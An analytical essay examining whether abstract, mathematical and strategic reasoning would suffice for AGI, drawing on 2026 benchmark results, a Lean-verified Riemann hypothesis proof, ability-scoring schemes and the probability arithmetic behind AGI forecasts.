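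In one test, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the key strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, though he never campaigned there. A fluent reasoner that doesn't notice the gap in its knowledge may still describe a strategy persuasively. GPT-5 scored zero on avoiding such inventions. A system could use good reasoning to catch the error, for instance by recalling where Napoleon was each year, but only if something prompts it to check.

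More reasoning can reduce speed, which is one of the missing abilities. GPT-5 often took a long time to answer when it reasoned in steps, and it scored only 3 out of 10 for speed. Slowness matters little for a proof, but Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards in time to avoid them.

### What tools can replace

A system that reasons well can use a search engine, a calculator or a file of notes, so it may not need every ability on the lists. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strong ability compensates for a weak one. They object that the workarounds hide the weakness and make a system look more general than it is. This matters less if AGI is defined by the jobs a system can do, because an employer has no reason to mind if the system looks up a fact instead of remembering it.

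Search is a good replacement for knowledge of public facts, but Burnell and colleagues point out that a history test no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. They still recommend testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, and giving people the same tools for comparison. One drawback is that a model then seems to become more intelligent whenever somebody improves the software around it.

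Long-term memory is harder to replace. Developers often put everything a model might need, such as an entire body of code, into its context each time it starts work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. The amount of rereading also grows faster than the experience does. If an assistant adds 5,000 words to its records every working day and rereads all of them each morning, after 250 days it will have accumulated 1.25 million words but read about 156 million.

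The assistant could keep notes instead and look up only the relevant ones. That should work well for an address or a shopping list, and even for a procedure that someone can write down, such as a new format for a balance sheet. It works less well when the assistant doesn't realise that a note is relevant. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants needed a hint to think of the story about the general, and searching notes for the word "tumour" would not have found that story either.

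Perception differs because a tool that sees is itself a perceptual component. A system could send each image to a program that describes it in words, but a short description of a maze will probably leave out dead ends that matter for solving it. A program that could supply the right details for any question would need excellent vision. It would be a fourth specialist, so the system would no longer support the claim that three are enough.

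External checkers can replace part of metacognition. If a program can test an answer, the system doesn't need to judge its own reliability. This works for computer code and formal proofs but not for a bid in an auction.

No tool yet seems to replace the ability to get better at something through experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that continually adjusts a model's weights as it works. But that module would be the missing ability itself rather than a workaround, and someone would have to build it.

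### Abstract puzzles in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, replaces the grids with small two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a sequence of moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. The model played the games through ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that lets every model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep.

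The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, called a provider adapter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that this harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Suppose the model discovers during a game that blue tiles open doors and red tiles do nothing. If it writes down only the discovery about blue tiles, it may waste moves on the red ones later. If its earlier reasoning is preserved, it still has both facts.

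OpenAI had noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the model's low scores puzzled the company, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The scores tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and enabled compaction, a feature that condenses a long history. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

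These results are the clearest evidence here that memory and reasoning make separate contributions. Astra's score differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, even though the model was the same. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Astra used its maximum reasoning effort in the Standard run, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the lower score. Although Astra is a strong reasoner, it apparently did much worse in that run because it kept less of what it had worked out.

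The results also help the case for the three modes, because the missing memory was easy to supply, at least for the length of a puzzle game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. It also reports complaints that the higher score depends on software that rival developers cannot use. That is a good reason to compare companies by the Standard score, but a weaker reason to dismiss the 99.9% score, since people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

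It is unclear whether the same technique would work over months. A puzzle game is short enough for a model to keep most of its reasoning or condense it without losing much. A year of an employee's experience is far longer, and nobody knows in advance which parts will be useful.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An even more impressive result came in mathematics on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it describes how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

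A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result. A computer can verify a valid proof of the wrong statement, so the communities used two more tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

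Claude worked with a mathematician, Alpöge. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's method depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says his contribution was a series of transformations to replace that tool, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He also says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. This account comes from an Anthropic employee, but whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on it.

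International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He also said that no human yet fully understands it. So at least one system can now contribute mathematics that its human partner could not follow. This is as strong a performance in mathematical reasoning as the claim that combining the three modes is enough for AGI could require.

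The missing abilities may also matter least in mathematics. Once Lean has accepted an intermediate result, the result stays in the library, and later steps can use it without anyone remembering the proof. The library thus acts as a long-term memory. By catching errors the model missed, Lean also replaces much of the metacognition the model would otherwise need. All the necessary information is in text, so the system doesn't need sight or hearing. Few other kinds of work have all of these advantages, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to how a system will perform without them.

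### The missing opponent

There is much less evidence about strategic reasoning. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. OpenAI also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. That game has opponents, but a fixed program controls them, and a player can do well by learning their patterns. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Pokémon FireRed has an opponent who tries to predict what the player will do.

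Ethan Mollick, who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, gave it a test with a strategic element. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and proposed prices and a marketing plan.

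The prices depend on what customers will pay and how competitors will respond, so the task does require strategic reasoning. But the model's judgments about customers and competitors can be tested only in the market. To earn the money, the model would also have to spend a year remembering customers, learning from sales and noticing when the plan had stopped working. These abilities are mostly outside the three modes.

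The achievements of 2026 therefore only partly test the claim that combining the three modes would be enough for artificial general intelligence. They show what happens when abstract and mathematical reasoning become very strong, but they leave strategic reasoning largely untested.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Several well-known people nevertheless concluded in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said so after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither defined AGI or specified a test or a standard of evidence. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI began as a technical term and that its meaning has shifted.

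The strength of Astra's case seems to depend heavily on the definition of AGI. It is probably strongest under Chollet's, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because Astra mastered unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. Even so, ARC Prize says a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI because, according to Live Science, the benchmark's closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

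EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks, so the announcement did not address the charter's standard of economically valuable work. Under either list of human abilities, ARC-AGI-3 is relevant mainly to reasoning and problem solving, and a high score can't make up for the lack of another ability.

Mollick's definition should be easier to meet. He asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer, leaving out physical tasks and dealing with other people. He was impressed with Fable 5.2. From a single request, it worked out how to control a small keyboard with light-up keys, apparently without any public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Yet he calls the model only "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important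 parts of many tasks. These are one user's impressions, not a systematic test, but they are notable because the model fell short even of a definition that excludes several of the abilities AI systems lack.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within a few years but says AI still lacks continuous learning, memory and consistency, among other things, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The article adds that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems and still make basic logical mistakes. Continuous learning and memory match gaps in both lists of abilities, but this does not independently confirm the second list, because Hassabis's own company produced it. Mollick, however, says the weaknesses he sees are no longer simple errors, possibly because he was using a newer model.

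The Riemann proof led Elon Musk to write on 22 November that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post. Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" for an AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, whereas the proof concerns only one.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He also said that robots cannot match what an untrained 8-year-old can do. The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, because they start their lessons with 17 years of experience in seeing and moving, and they can't drive safely in all conditions either. But that experience also supports his argument, because people keep what they learn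 from everyday life and use it to learn the next skill quickly, and no amount of skill at proofs provides that ability.

The three modes also leave out what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Burnell and colleagues treat such tendencies, including willingness to take risks and respect for human values, as separate from cognitive ability and just as important for deciding whether to use a system. A system might have every ability on both lists and still be too untrustworthy for most jobs. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because of safety concerns.

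### Could strong reasoners build what is missing?

The weaker claim, that the three modes would only lead to AGI, doesn't need the third premise. The Riemann proof makes this claim more plausible. If a person can choose a promising approach and a model can then take it further than the person could, the same division of labour might work for research on memory or vision.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that some gaps are easier to close than they look. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores without improving the model's own reasoning. In OpenAI's account, the company's staff worked this out, but a model that is good at programming could presumably try many such changes and keep the ones that help.

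Continual learning is likely to be harder. A module that keeps adjusting a model's weights has to add new knowledge without damaging what is already there, and training a language model in one area often makes it worse in others. An AI researcher would also need a way to tell whether an attempt had worked. Lean can check a proof immediately and reliably, but nothing comparable exists for the missing abilities. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, which are mostly the abilities that the three modes leave out. A system trying to build these abilities would therefore first have to help devise ways to measure them.

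Better reasoning also can't shorten some experiments. Researchers can test some kinds of memory quickly because a model can read a year's worth of documents in much less than a year, but a test of whether an assistant gets better at working with the same colleagues over many months has to run for those months. Robots and self-driving cars have to collect much of their experience in the physical world, although simulations can supply part of it.

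The work that AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose a system does 80% of the work on a project instantly, and people take as long as before on the remaining 20%. The project then goes five times as fast, and no further improvement in the system's reasoning will speed it up. If the system takes over 95% of the work, the limit rises to 20 times. Progress therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, which may be the ones that require the missing abilities. One such ability is memory, since a researcher who can't remember why last month's experiment failed may well repeat it.

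People who expect strong reasoners to lead to AGI often have in mind a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Whether such a loop sustains itself depends on how much further progress each improvement brings. If an initial improvement counts as one unit, and each unit of progress leads to *r* further units, then total progress is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1. The loop doubles the initial improvement before dying out if *r* is 0.5, and multiplies it by ten if *r* is 0.9. It sustains itself only if *r* is at least 1.

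A laboratory could therefore get a lot of help from AI without having a self-sustaining loop. Researchers also can't infer *r* from the share of research tasks that AI performs, because a system might write almost all of a laboratory's code while progress still depended on scarce computing power or a few human decisions. To estimate *r*, they would have to measure how much faster AI itself improves with its help, and whether each round of improvement brings as much progress as the one before.

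The weaker claim could be true even if people have to keep the loop going. If human researchers choose the problems, design the tests and collect the data, a system with the three modes might well help them build an AGI. How much of the success could be credited to the three modes would depend on how much of the work the system did. A system that designed a working form of continual learning with little guidance would support the claim. If it only wrote the code for a human design, it would be a very useful tool, but people would still have supplied the missing idea.

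## How separate abilities are counted in AGI scores and forecasts

An AI system can be excellent at reasoning but have almost no long-term memory. To express its distance from AGI as a single number, evaluators have to decide how much each ability counts. Similarly, forecasters have to combine the chances that developers will supply each missing ability by a certain date.

### How much the three modes count towards a total

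Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities out of 10 points each, add up the points, and define AGI as a total of 100%. GPT-5 scores 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, and its scores on individual abilities range from 10 for mathematics to 0 for long-term memory storage.

Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning cover most of the three modes of reasoning. A system that was perfect at both but could do nothing else would score 20%. GPT-5 already had 17 of those 20 points, so perfecting both would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%.

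Strategic reasoning has even less influence on the total. The tests closest to it are theory of mind, worth 2 points, and planning, worth 1, and GPT-5 got full marks on both. One of the sample questions is whether a shopper is likely to know that the can she has picked up contains mouldy crisps, which is much easier than predicting a rival's bid. A model could therefore become far better at outguessing opponents without gaining a point. The same is true of mathematics, where GPT-5 also got full marks, so helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to a model's total. This is because the definition is based on what well-educated adults can commonly do, and performance beyond that level earns no extra points.

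Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score 67.5%. The choice of tests also affects scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gives equal weight to four categories of test. When it introduced harder tests, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or less, according to VentureBeat, although no model had become worse.

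In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher, but their scores on other rankings can't be converted into this total. Epoch AI, for example, gives Claude Fable 5 about 162 on its Capabilities Index and GPT-4 about 126, but no value on that index represents the abilities of an educated adult. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring rule, a model with no long-term memory storage cannot score more than 90%.

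### Averages that penalise a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple total lets strength in one ability offset complete failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages called generalised means. If the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ each lie between 0 and 1, the generalised mean with exponent *p* is

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

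With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. Low scores gain influence as *p* falls. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3, the harmonic mean 0.18 and the minimum 0.1.

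The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes it zero whatever the other nine are. Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too lenient. He considers the minimum too strict to be a useful measure of progress, since it doesn't change until the weakest ability improves. His coherence measure is the average of the generalised mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He calculates 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using scores for GPT-5 that add up to 58% instead of 57%.

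The table applies each average to GPT-5's published scores, then to two hypothetical sets of improved scores. One raises memory storage from 0 to 3 out of 10, a case Fourati also considers. The other raises on-the-spot reasoning from 7 to 10.

| Average | GPT-5 | With better memory | With perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 0% |
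| Minimum | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 23% | 54% | 24% |

Both improvements add 3 points to the arithmetic mean. On the coherence measure, adding a little memory raises the score by about 30 points, while making reasoning perfect raises it by about one. If the coherence measure is right, further progress in the three modes would bring such a system almost no closer to AGI.

However, the measure depends on how Fourati handles zeros. The harmonic mean requires dividing by each score, so he replaces every zero with one millionth. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which would be zero without this replacement. It would be about 39% if he had used 1% instead, and about 4% if he had used one trillionth. The coherence measure is less sensitive to the choice, but replacing the zero with 1% would still raise it from 24% to about 36%. An ordinary memory test can hardly distinguish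 an ability of 1% from one of a millionth, so the exact coherence figure doesn't mean much.

Fourati also argues that his measure agrees better with difficult external tests. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% was closer than its arithmetic mean to its results on the second version of ARC, about 10 to 18% depending on the model's setting. That agreement was probably a coincidence. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members predict future events, expected the best score on that benchmark before 2027 to be about 96.5%. The benchmark doesn't test memory over days or weeks, so a model could reach that score while still scoring zero for storage. Even with full marks for the other nine abilities, its coherence score would be only about 38%.

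Strict averages also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for one part of it, adapting to an unstated rule. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean to the parts, the 70% fell to 19%, and it stayed above zero only because the zero was replaced. Hearing includes musical judgment, and someone who can't tell which of two notes is higher might get a zero for it. A strict geometric mean of all the parts would then give that person zero overall. A strict average therefore makes sense only if general intelligence requires every item on the list.

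### Can a strong ability make up for a weak one?

Fourati favors strict averages mainly because he thinks abilities depend on one another. He cites the positive correlations between people's scores on different tests, but abilities can be correlated without depending on each other. His examples of limited working memory or slow processing holding back reasoning are better evidence, because in them one ability restricts another.

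Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the total score as the arithmetic mean of ten ability scores, even though they compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

How much a weakness matters depends on the work. Suppose that 70% of the tasks in an office job can be finished within a day from the documents supplied, and the other 30% depend on remembering weeks of earlier work. A system that has every ability except long-term memory could do 70% of the job. If written notes were good enough for half of the remaining tasks, it could do 85%. Neither the arithmetic mean of its ability scores (90%) nor the geometric mean (zero) predicts these percentages, which would be different in another job.

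The arithmetic mean gives too high a score to a system that lacks an ability most work requires, and the geometric mean gives too low a score to one that lacks an ability it usually doesn't need. If AGI is defined by economically valuable work, it would be best to measure that work directly. If it is defined by human abilities, each important ability needs its own minimum standard, because a system can get a high total without having all of them.

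### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol that compares a system with people on each of the ten faculties separately and produces no total score. Evaluators would give the system several tasks per faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible, vary in format, and include some that people find easy but AI systems find hard. Evaluators should keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on the answers, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.

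A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the evaluators would calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms.

Comparing a system with a sample of people can change what its score means. Suppose a system scores 60% on both a memory test and a hard mathematics test. If nearly everyone in the sample scores above 90% on memory and below 40% on mathematics, the system ranks near the bottom on memory and near the top on mathematics. An average of raw scores would treat the two results as equal.

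Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. Under a standard statistical model in which every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the average correlation between human tests, the figure would be one in 11.

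A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues suggest that level partly because researchers cannot reliably estimate the highest score in a population from a sample. They also ask evaluators to report how uncertain each result is, because a model may give different answers to the same question, and a task meant to test attention may partly test something else. The paper illustrates the protocol with three hypothetical systems and doesn't score any real ones.

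IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people can reasonably disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues set 100% at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Half of Burnell and colleagues' human sample is by definition at or below the median, so a system could pass the median on every faculty and still score well below 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

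### The chance that every part is ready

Forecasts built from separate abilities also raise the question of what happens when one is missing. Suppose AGI needed only the three modes of reasoning, and each had an 80% chance of being good enough by 2030. To find the chance that all three are good enough by then, imagine 100 equally likely futures. Each mode is late in 20 of them.

- If all three modes are late in the same 20 futures, everything is ready in the other 80.
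- If no two modes are ever late in the same future, something is late in 60 futures and everything is ready in only 40.
- If the modes are independent, everything is ready in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of futures.

The three forecasts of 80% are therefore compatible with any overall chance from 40 to 80%.

Now suppose that AGI also needs continual learning, which has a 40% chance of being ready. The overall chance then can't exceed 40%. If all four abilities are independent, it is about 20%, and it would rise to 40% only if the three modes of reasoning became certain. Good news about mathematics should therefore have a limited effect on this AGI forecast, unless it also makes continual learning more likely.

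It might do so, because the same companies, chips and researchers contribute to all the parts, and benchmark scores for different skills tend to rise together. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each mode has a 98% chance of being ready by 2030 if it is fast and a 62% chance if it is slow. The average for each mode is still 80%, but the chance that all three are ready is now 0.5 × (0.98³ + 0.62³), or 59%.

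The effect grows with the number of abilities. If ten abilities each have an 80% chance, the chance of having all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, under independence and 41% under the fast-or-slow assumption. A forecaster who uses one of the ten-ability lists and assumes the abilities are independent could therefore be far too pessimistic, even if every individual estimate is right.

Multiplying probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. In the same illustration, if abstract reasoning is ready, progress was probably fast, so the chance that mathematical reasoning is ready too rises from 80% to 84%. If both are ready, the chance for strategic reasoning is 88%. Multiplying 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 gives the right answer of 59%, while using 80% for all three gives the wrong one.

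A long list of stages can also make a forecast too pessimistic, because developers may not need every stage. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI doesn't need continual learning, perhaps because notes and very long contexts are good enough. The chance that continual learning doesn't prevent AGI by 2030 is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 55% instead of 40%. But a list that leaves out a necessary stage makes the forecast too optimistic.

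Shared causes can also delay all the abilities at once. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that better AI requires exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers, and that this growth will probably meet limits around 2030. It concludes, in a deliberate simplification, that either AGI will arrive by about then or progress will slow considerably. If that is right and AGI has not arrived by then, progress on every ability on the list would slow. Another new source of progress could postpone the limits, however, and 80,000 Hours notes that new sources have appeared every couple of years.

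### A forecast that combines four tests

A well-known forecast that depends on several abilities at once is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The system has to do four things:

- pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to work out from a typed conversation whether they are talking to a person or a machine
- resolve ambiguous pronouns, as in "The van couldn't pass under the bridge because it was too low"
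- score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

One unified system has to do all four and should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on a question. A set of subsystems assembled for the individual tests does not qualify, so four unconnected specialists behind a selector could pass every test and still not meet the conditions. The question's conditions are therefore based on the view that a collection of narrow parts isn't general.

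The tests cover the three modes of reasoning unevenly. The exam requires mathematics, and the Atari game requires exploration and learning. The Turing test comes closest to testing strategic reasoning, because the judges choose their questions to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes it as the hardest of the four for that reason. None of the tests contains abstract puzzles like those in ARC.

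According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick thought that AI had met three of the four conditions by February 2026. He credited GPT-3 with meeting the pronoun condition, GPT-4 the exam condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test condition, which left only the Atari game. Three different models don't satisfy the requirement for a single system, though a later model could probably do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. It is less clear whether GPT-4.5's Turing test was as strict as the question requires.

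If Mollick was right, the forecast was by then mostly about one video game. Somebody also has to run the test and announce the result, and a company with a capable system may see little point in doing so. A qualifying announcement could therefore come long after a system first had the abilities.

The forecast has moved in both directions:

| Forecast made in | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
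|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Metaculus) | 12 November 2027 | December 2025 to June 2032 |
| June 2026 (Metaculus) | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| October 2026 (Metaculus) | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

The median moved seven months later and then almost ten months earlier. In October the forecast gave a 25% chance to dates up to 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have expected the question to count a system that already existed, and others may not have updated their predictions. The fall in the upper date, from 2032 to 2029, suggests that forecasters had come to see very long delays as less likely.

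In October, the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question about the first "general" AI system was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. The medians for the two questions are more than three years apart, yet news reports could describe either as the expected date of AGI.

Metaculus members also gave a median of 28.1 months between a weakly general system and the first superintelligent one. Adding this to September 2027, the median date for a weakly general system, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for a general system, even though a superintelligent system would presumably be general too. Only 357 people answered the question about the interval, compared with about 1,800 and 1,900 for the other two, but the medians might be inconsistent even if the same people had answered all three.

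### Forecasting a benchmark and then the gaps

The same arithmetic affects a method that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used. The group first estimates when AI systems will reach a high score on a benchmark, then how long developers will need to close the gaps between that score and the full ability. The advantage of this method is that it starts from a measurable trend without assuming that a system with a high score has the full ability.

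The gaps are harder to forecast than the benchmark. Suppose two gaps remain, developers close them one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 36. If the times are independent, the median total is 42 months, although a forecaster might add the two 6-month medians and expect 12. The chance of finishing in 12 months is only 36%. If the gaps share their causes, so that both are quick or both are slow, the median total is 12 months, but there is a 40% chance that the work takes 72.

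If developers can work on both gaps at once, the total is the longer of the two times, not the sum. If the times are also independent, the median total is 36 months. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to decide how closely the gaps are related and whether developers can work on them in parallel. In this example, those decisions change the median from 6 months to 42, even though the estimates for the individual gaps stay the same.

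Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, apply similar reasoning to the abilities where GPT-5 lost points, sorting them by whether they need ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change that reshapes the whole field. They think ordinary work should be enough to fix the weaknesses in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and the rest of on-the-spot reasoning, as well as the tendency to invent facts. Continual learning needs a breakthrough, but probably not one that reshapes the field.

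Their evidence is strongest where scores show a trend. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. The human average is 88.9%, which models would reach about ten months after GPT-5 if scores kept rising at that rate. On a test of remembering where things are, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7%.

They also argue that some apparent weaknesses in reasoning come from weak vision. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a matrix-puzzle IQ test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Better vision could raise scores in several areas at once, which is another reason to expect correlated progress.

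Two other gaps have no useful trend. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help. For memory storage, where the score was still zero, they are optimistic because companies are giving the problem attention and people in the industry consider some ideas promising.

Khoja, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

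The high threshold partly removes the problem with arithmetic means. To score more than 95%, a system must lose fewer than 5 points on any one ability, so it needs more than half the points for memory storage. With a threshold of 90%, a system could pass with no memory storage.

The forecast's 50% chance overall also requires at least a 50% chance of sufficient progress on every indispensable ability, including memory storage. If all seven areas that Khoja and Hiscott discuss had to improve, and their chances were independent and equal, each would need about a 91% chance of improving enough by the end of 2028. That seems high for an area that still needs a breakthrough. The forecast is easier to defend if progress is strongly correlated across areas, or if Khoja is nearly certain of progress in the areas that need only ordinary engineering.

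### "We just need X"

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) rejects the reasoning behind many such forecasts. He often hears people argue that AI lacks only one thing, such as memory, self-play or continual learning, and that adding it will produce AGI, or that earlier obstacles are gone, so AGI could arrive at any time. He replies that a bridge doesn't stay up merely because nobody can see why it would fall, and that somebody has to understand enough to build one that works.

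Benson-Tilsen also objects that a system may achieve a much weaker version of an ability than people had in mind. The program AlphaZero became very strong at board games by playing against itself, but children's play has far more structure than that. Similarly, a module that stores facts overnight would count as continual learning, but it would not let a system learn a profession as a person can. He doubts that continued training with present methods would let language models form new concepts as quickly as people do.

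Both objections apply to the claim that combining the three modes would be enough for AGI. A system that does well at poker or guessing games may be reasoning strategically in those games without having the general ability. A list of gaps also includes only the gaps people have noticed. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that developers will close every listed gap by some date, but there is only a 50% chance that the list is complete, the forecast for AGI by that date should be closer to 40%. This assumes that the two are independent and that any unlisted gap would delay AGI past that date.

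Benson-Tilsen reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, replied that things that grow often do succeed unless something stops them. Kokotajlo's example is animal breeders, who got results without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen accepts the example but thinks AI is different, because breeders start with animals that evolution has already made highly capable. He would expect AGI much sooner if developers were modifying copies of human brains.

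Another reply is that so many people are working on AGI that somebody will find whatever is missing. That may be a good reason to expect the missing ideas eventually, but Benson-Tilsen points out that it doesn't show that anyone has them now. A forecaster who relies on this argument still has to estimate how long finding them will take.

Khoja and Hiscott's article suggests a stronger reply. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 in about two years, following a breakthrough that didn't require a new theory of intelligence. If one apparently fundamental gap could close that way, the gap in memory might too. Benson-Tilsen answers that when a system does something impressive, people should also consider that the task may require less general intelligence than they had thought.

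That answer is sometimes correct, but it could excuse any result, so it matters whether he can name results that would change his mind. When a commenter asked for some, he suggested an AI that invents many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, does insightful science on its own, or matches the language models of the time using 1/300 of the training data. He worried that someone might meet the last test through a loophole, such as training a small model on the internal states of a large one. He also objected that people rely on many sound judgments that they can't turn into precise bets.

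The results of 2026 count somewhat against his position. He had argued that language models would fail at recognising or using new analogies long before people did, yet GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. The Riemann proof comes closer to meeting his own tests but doesn't meet them, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics.

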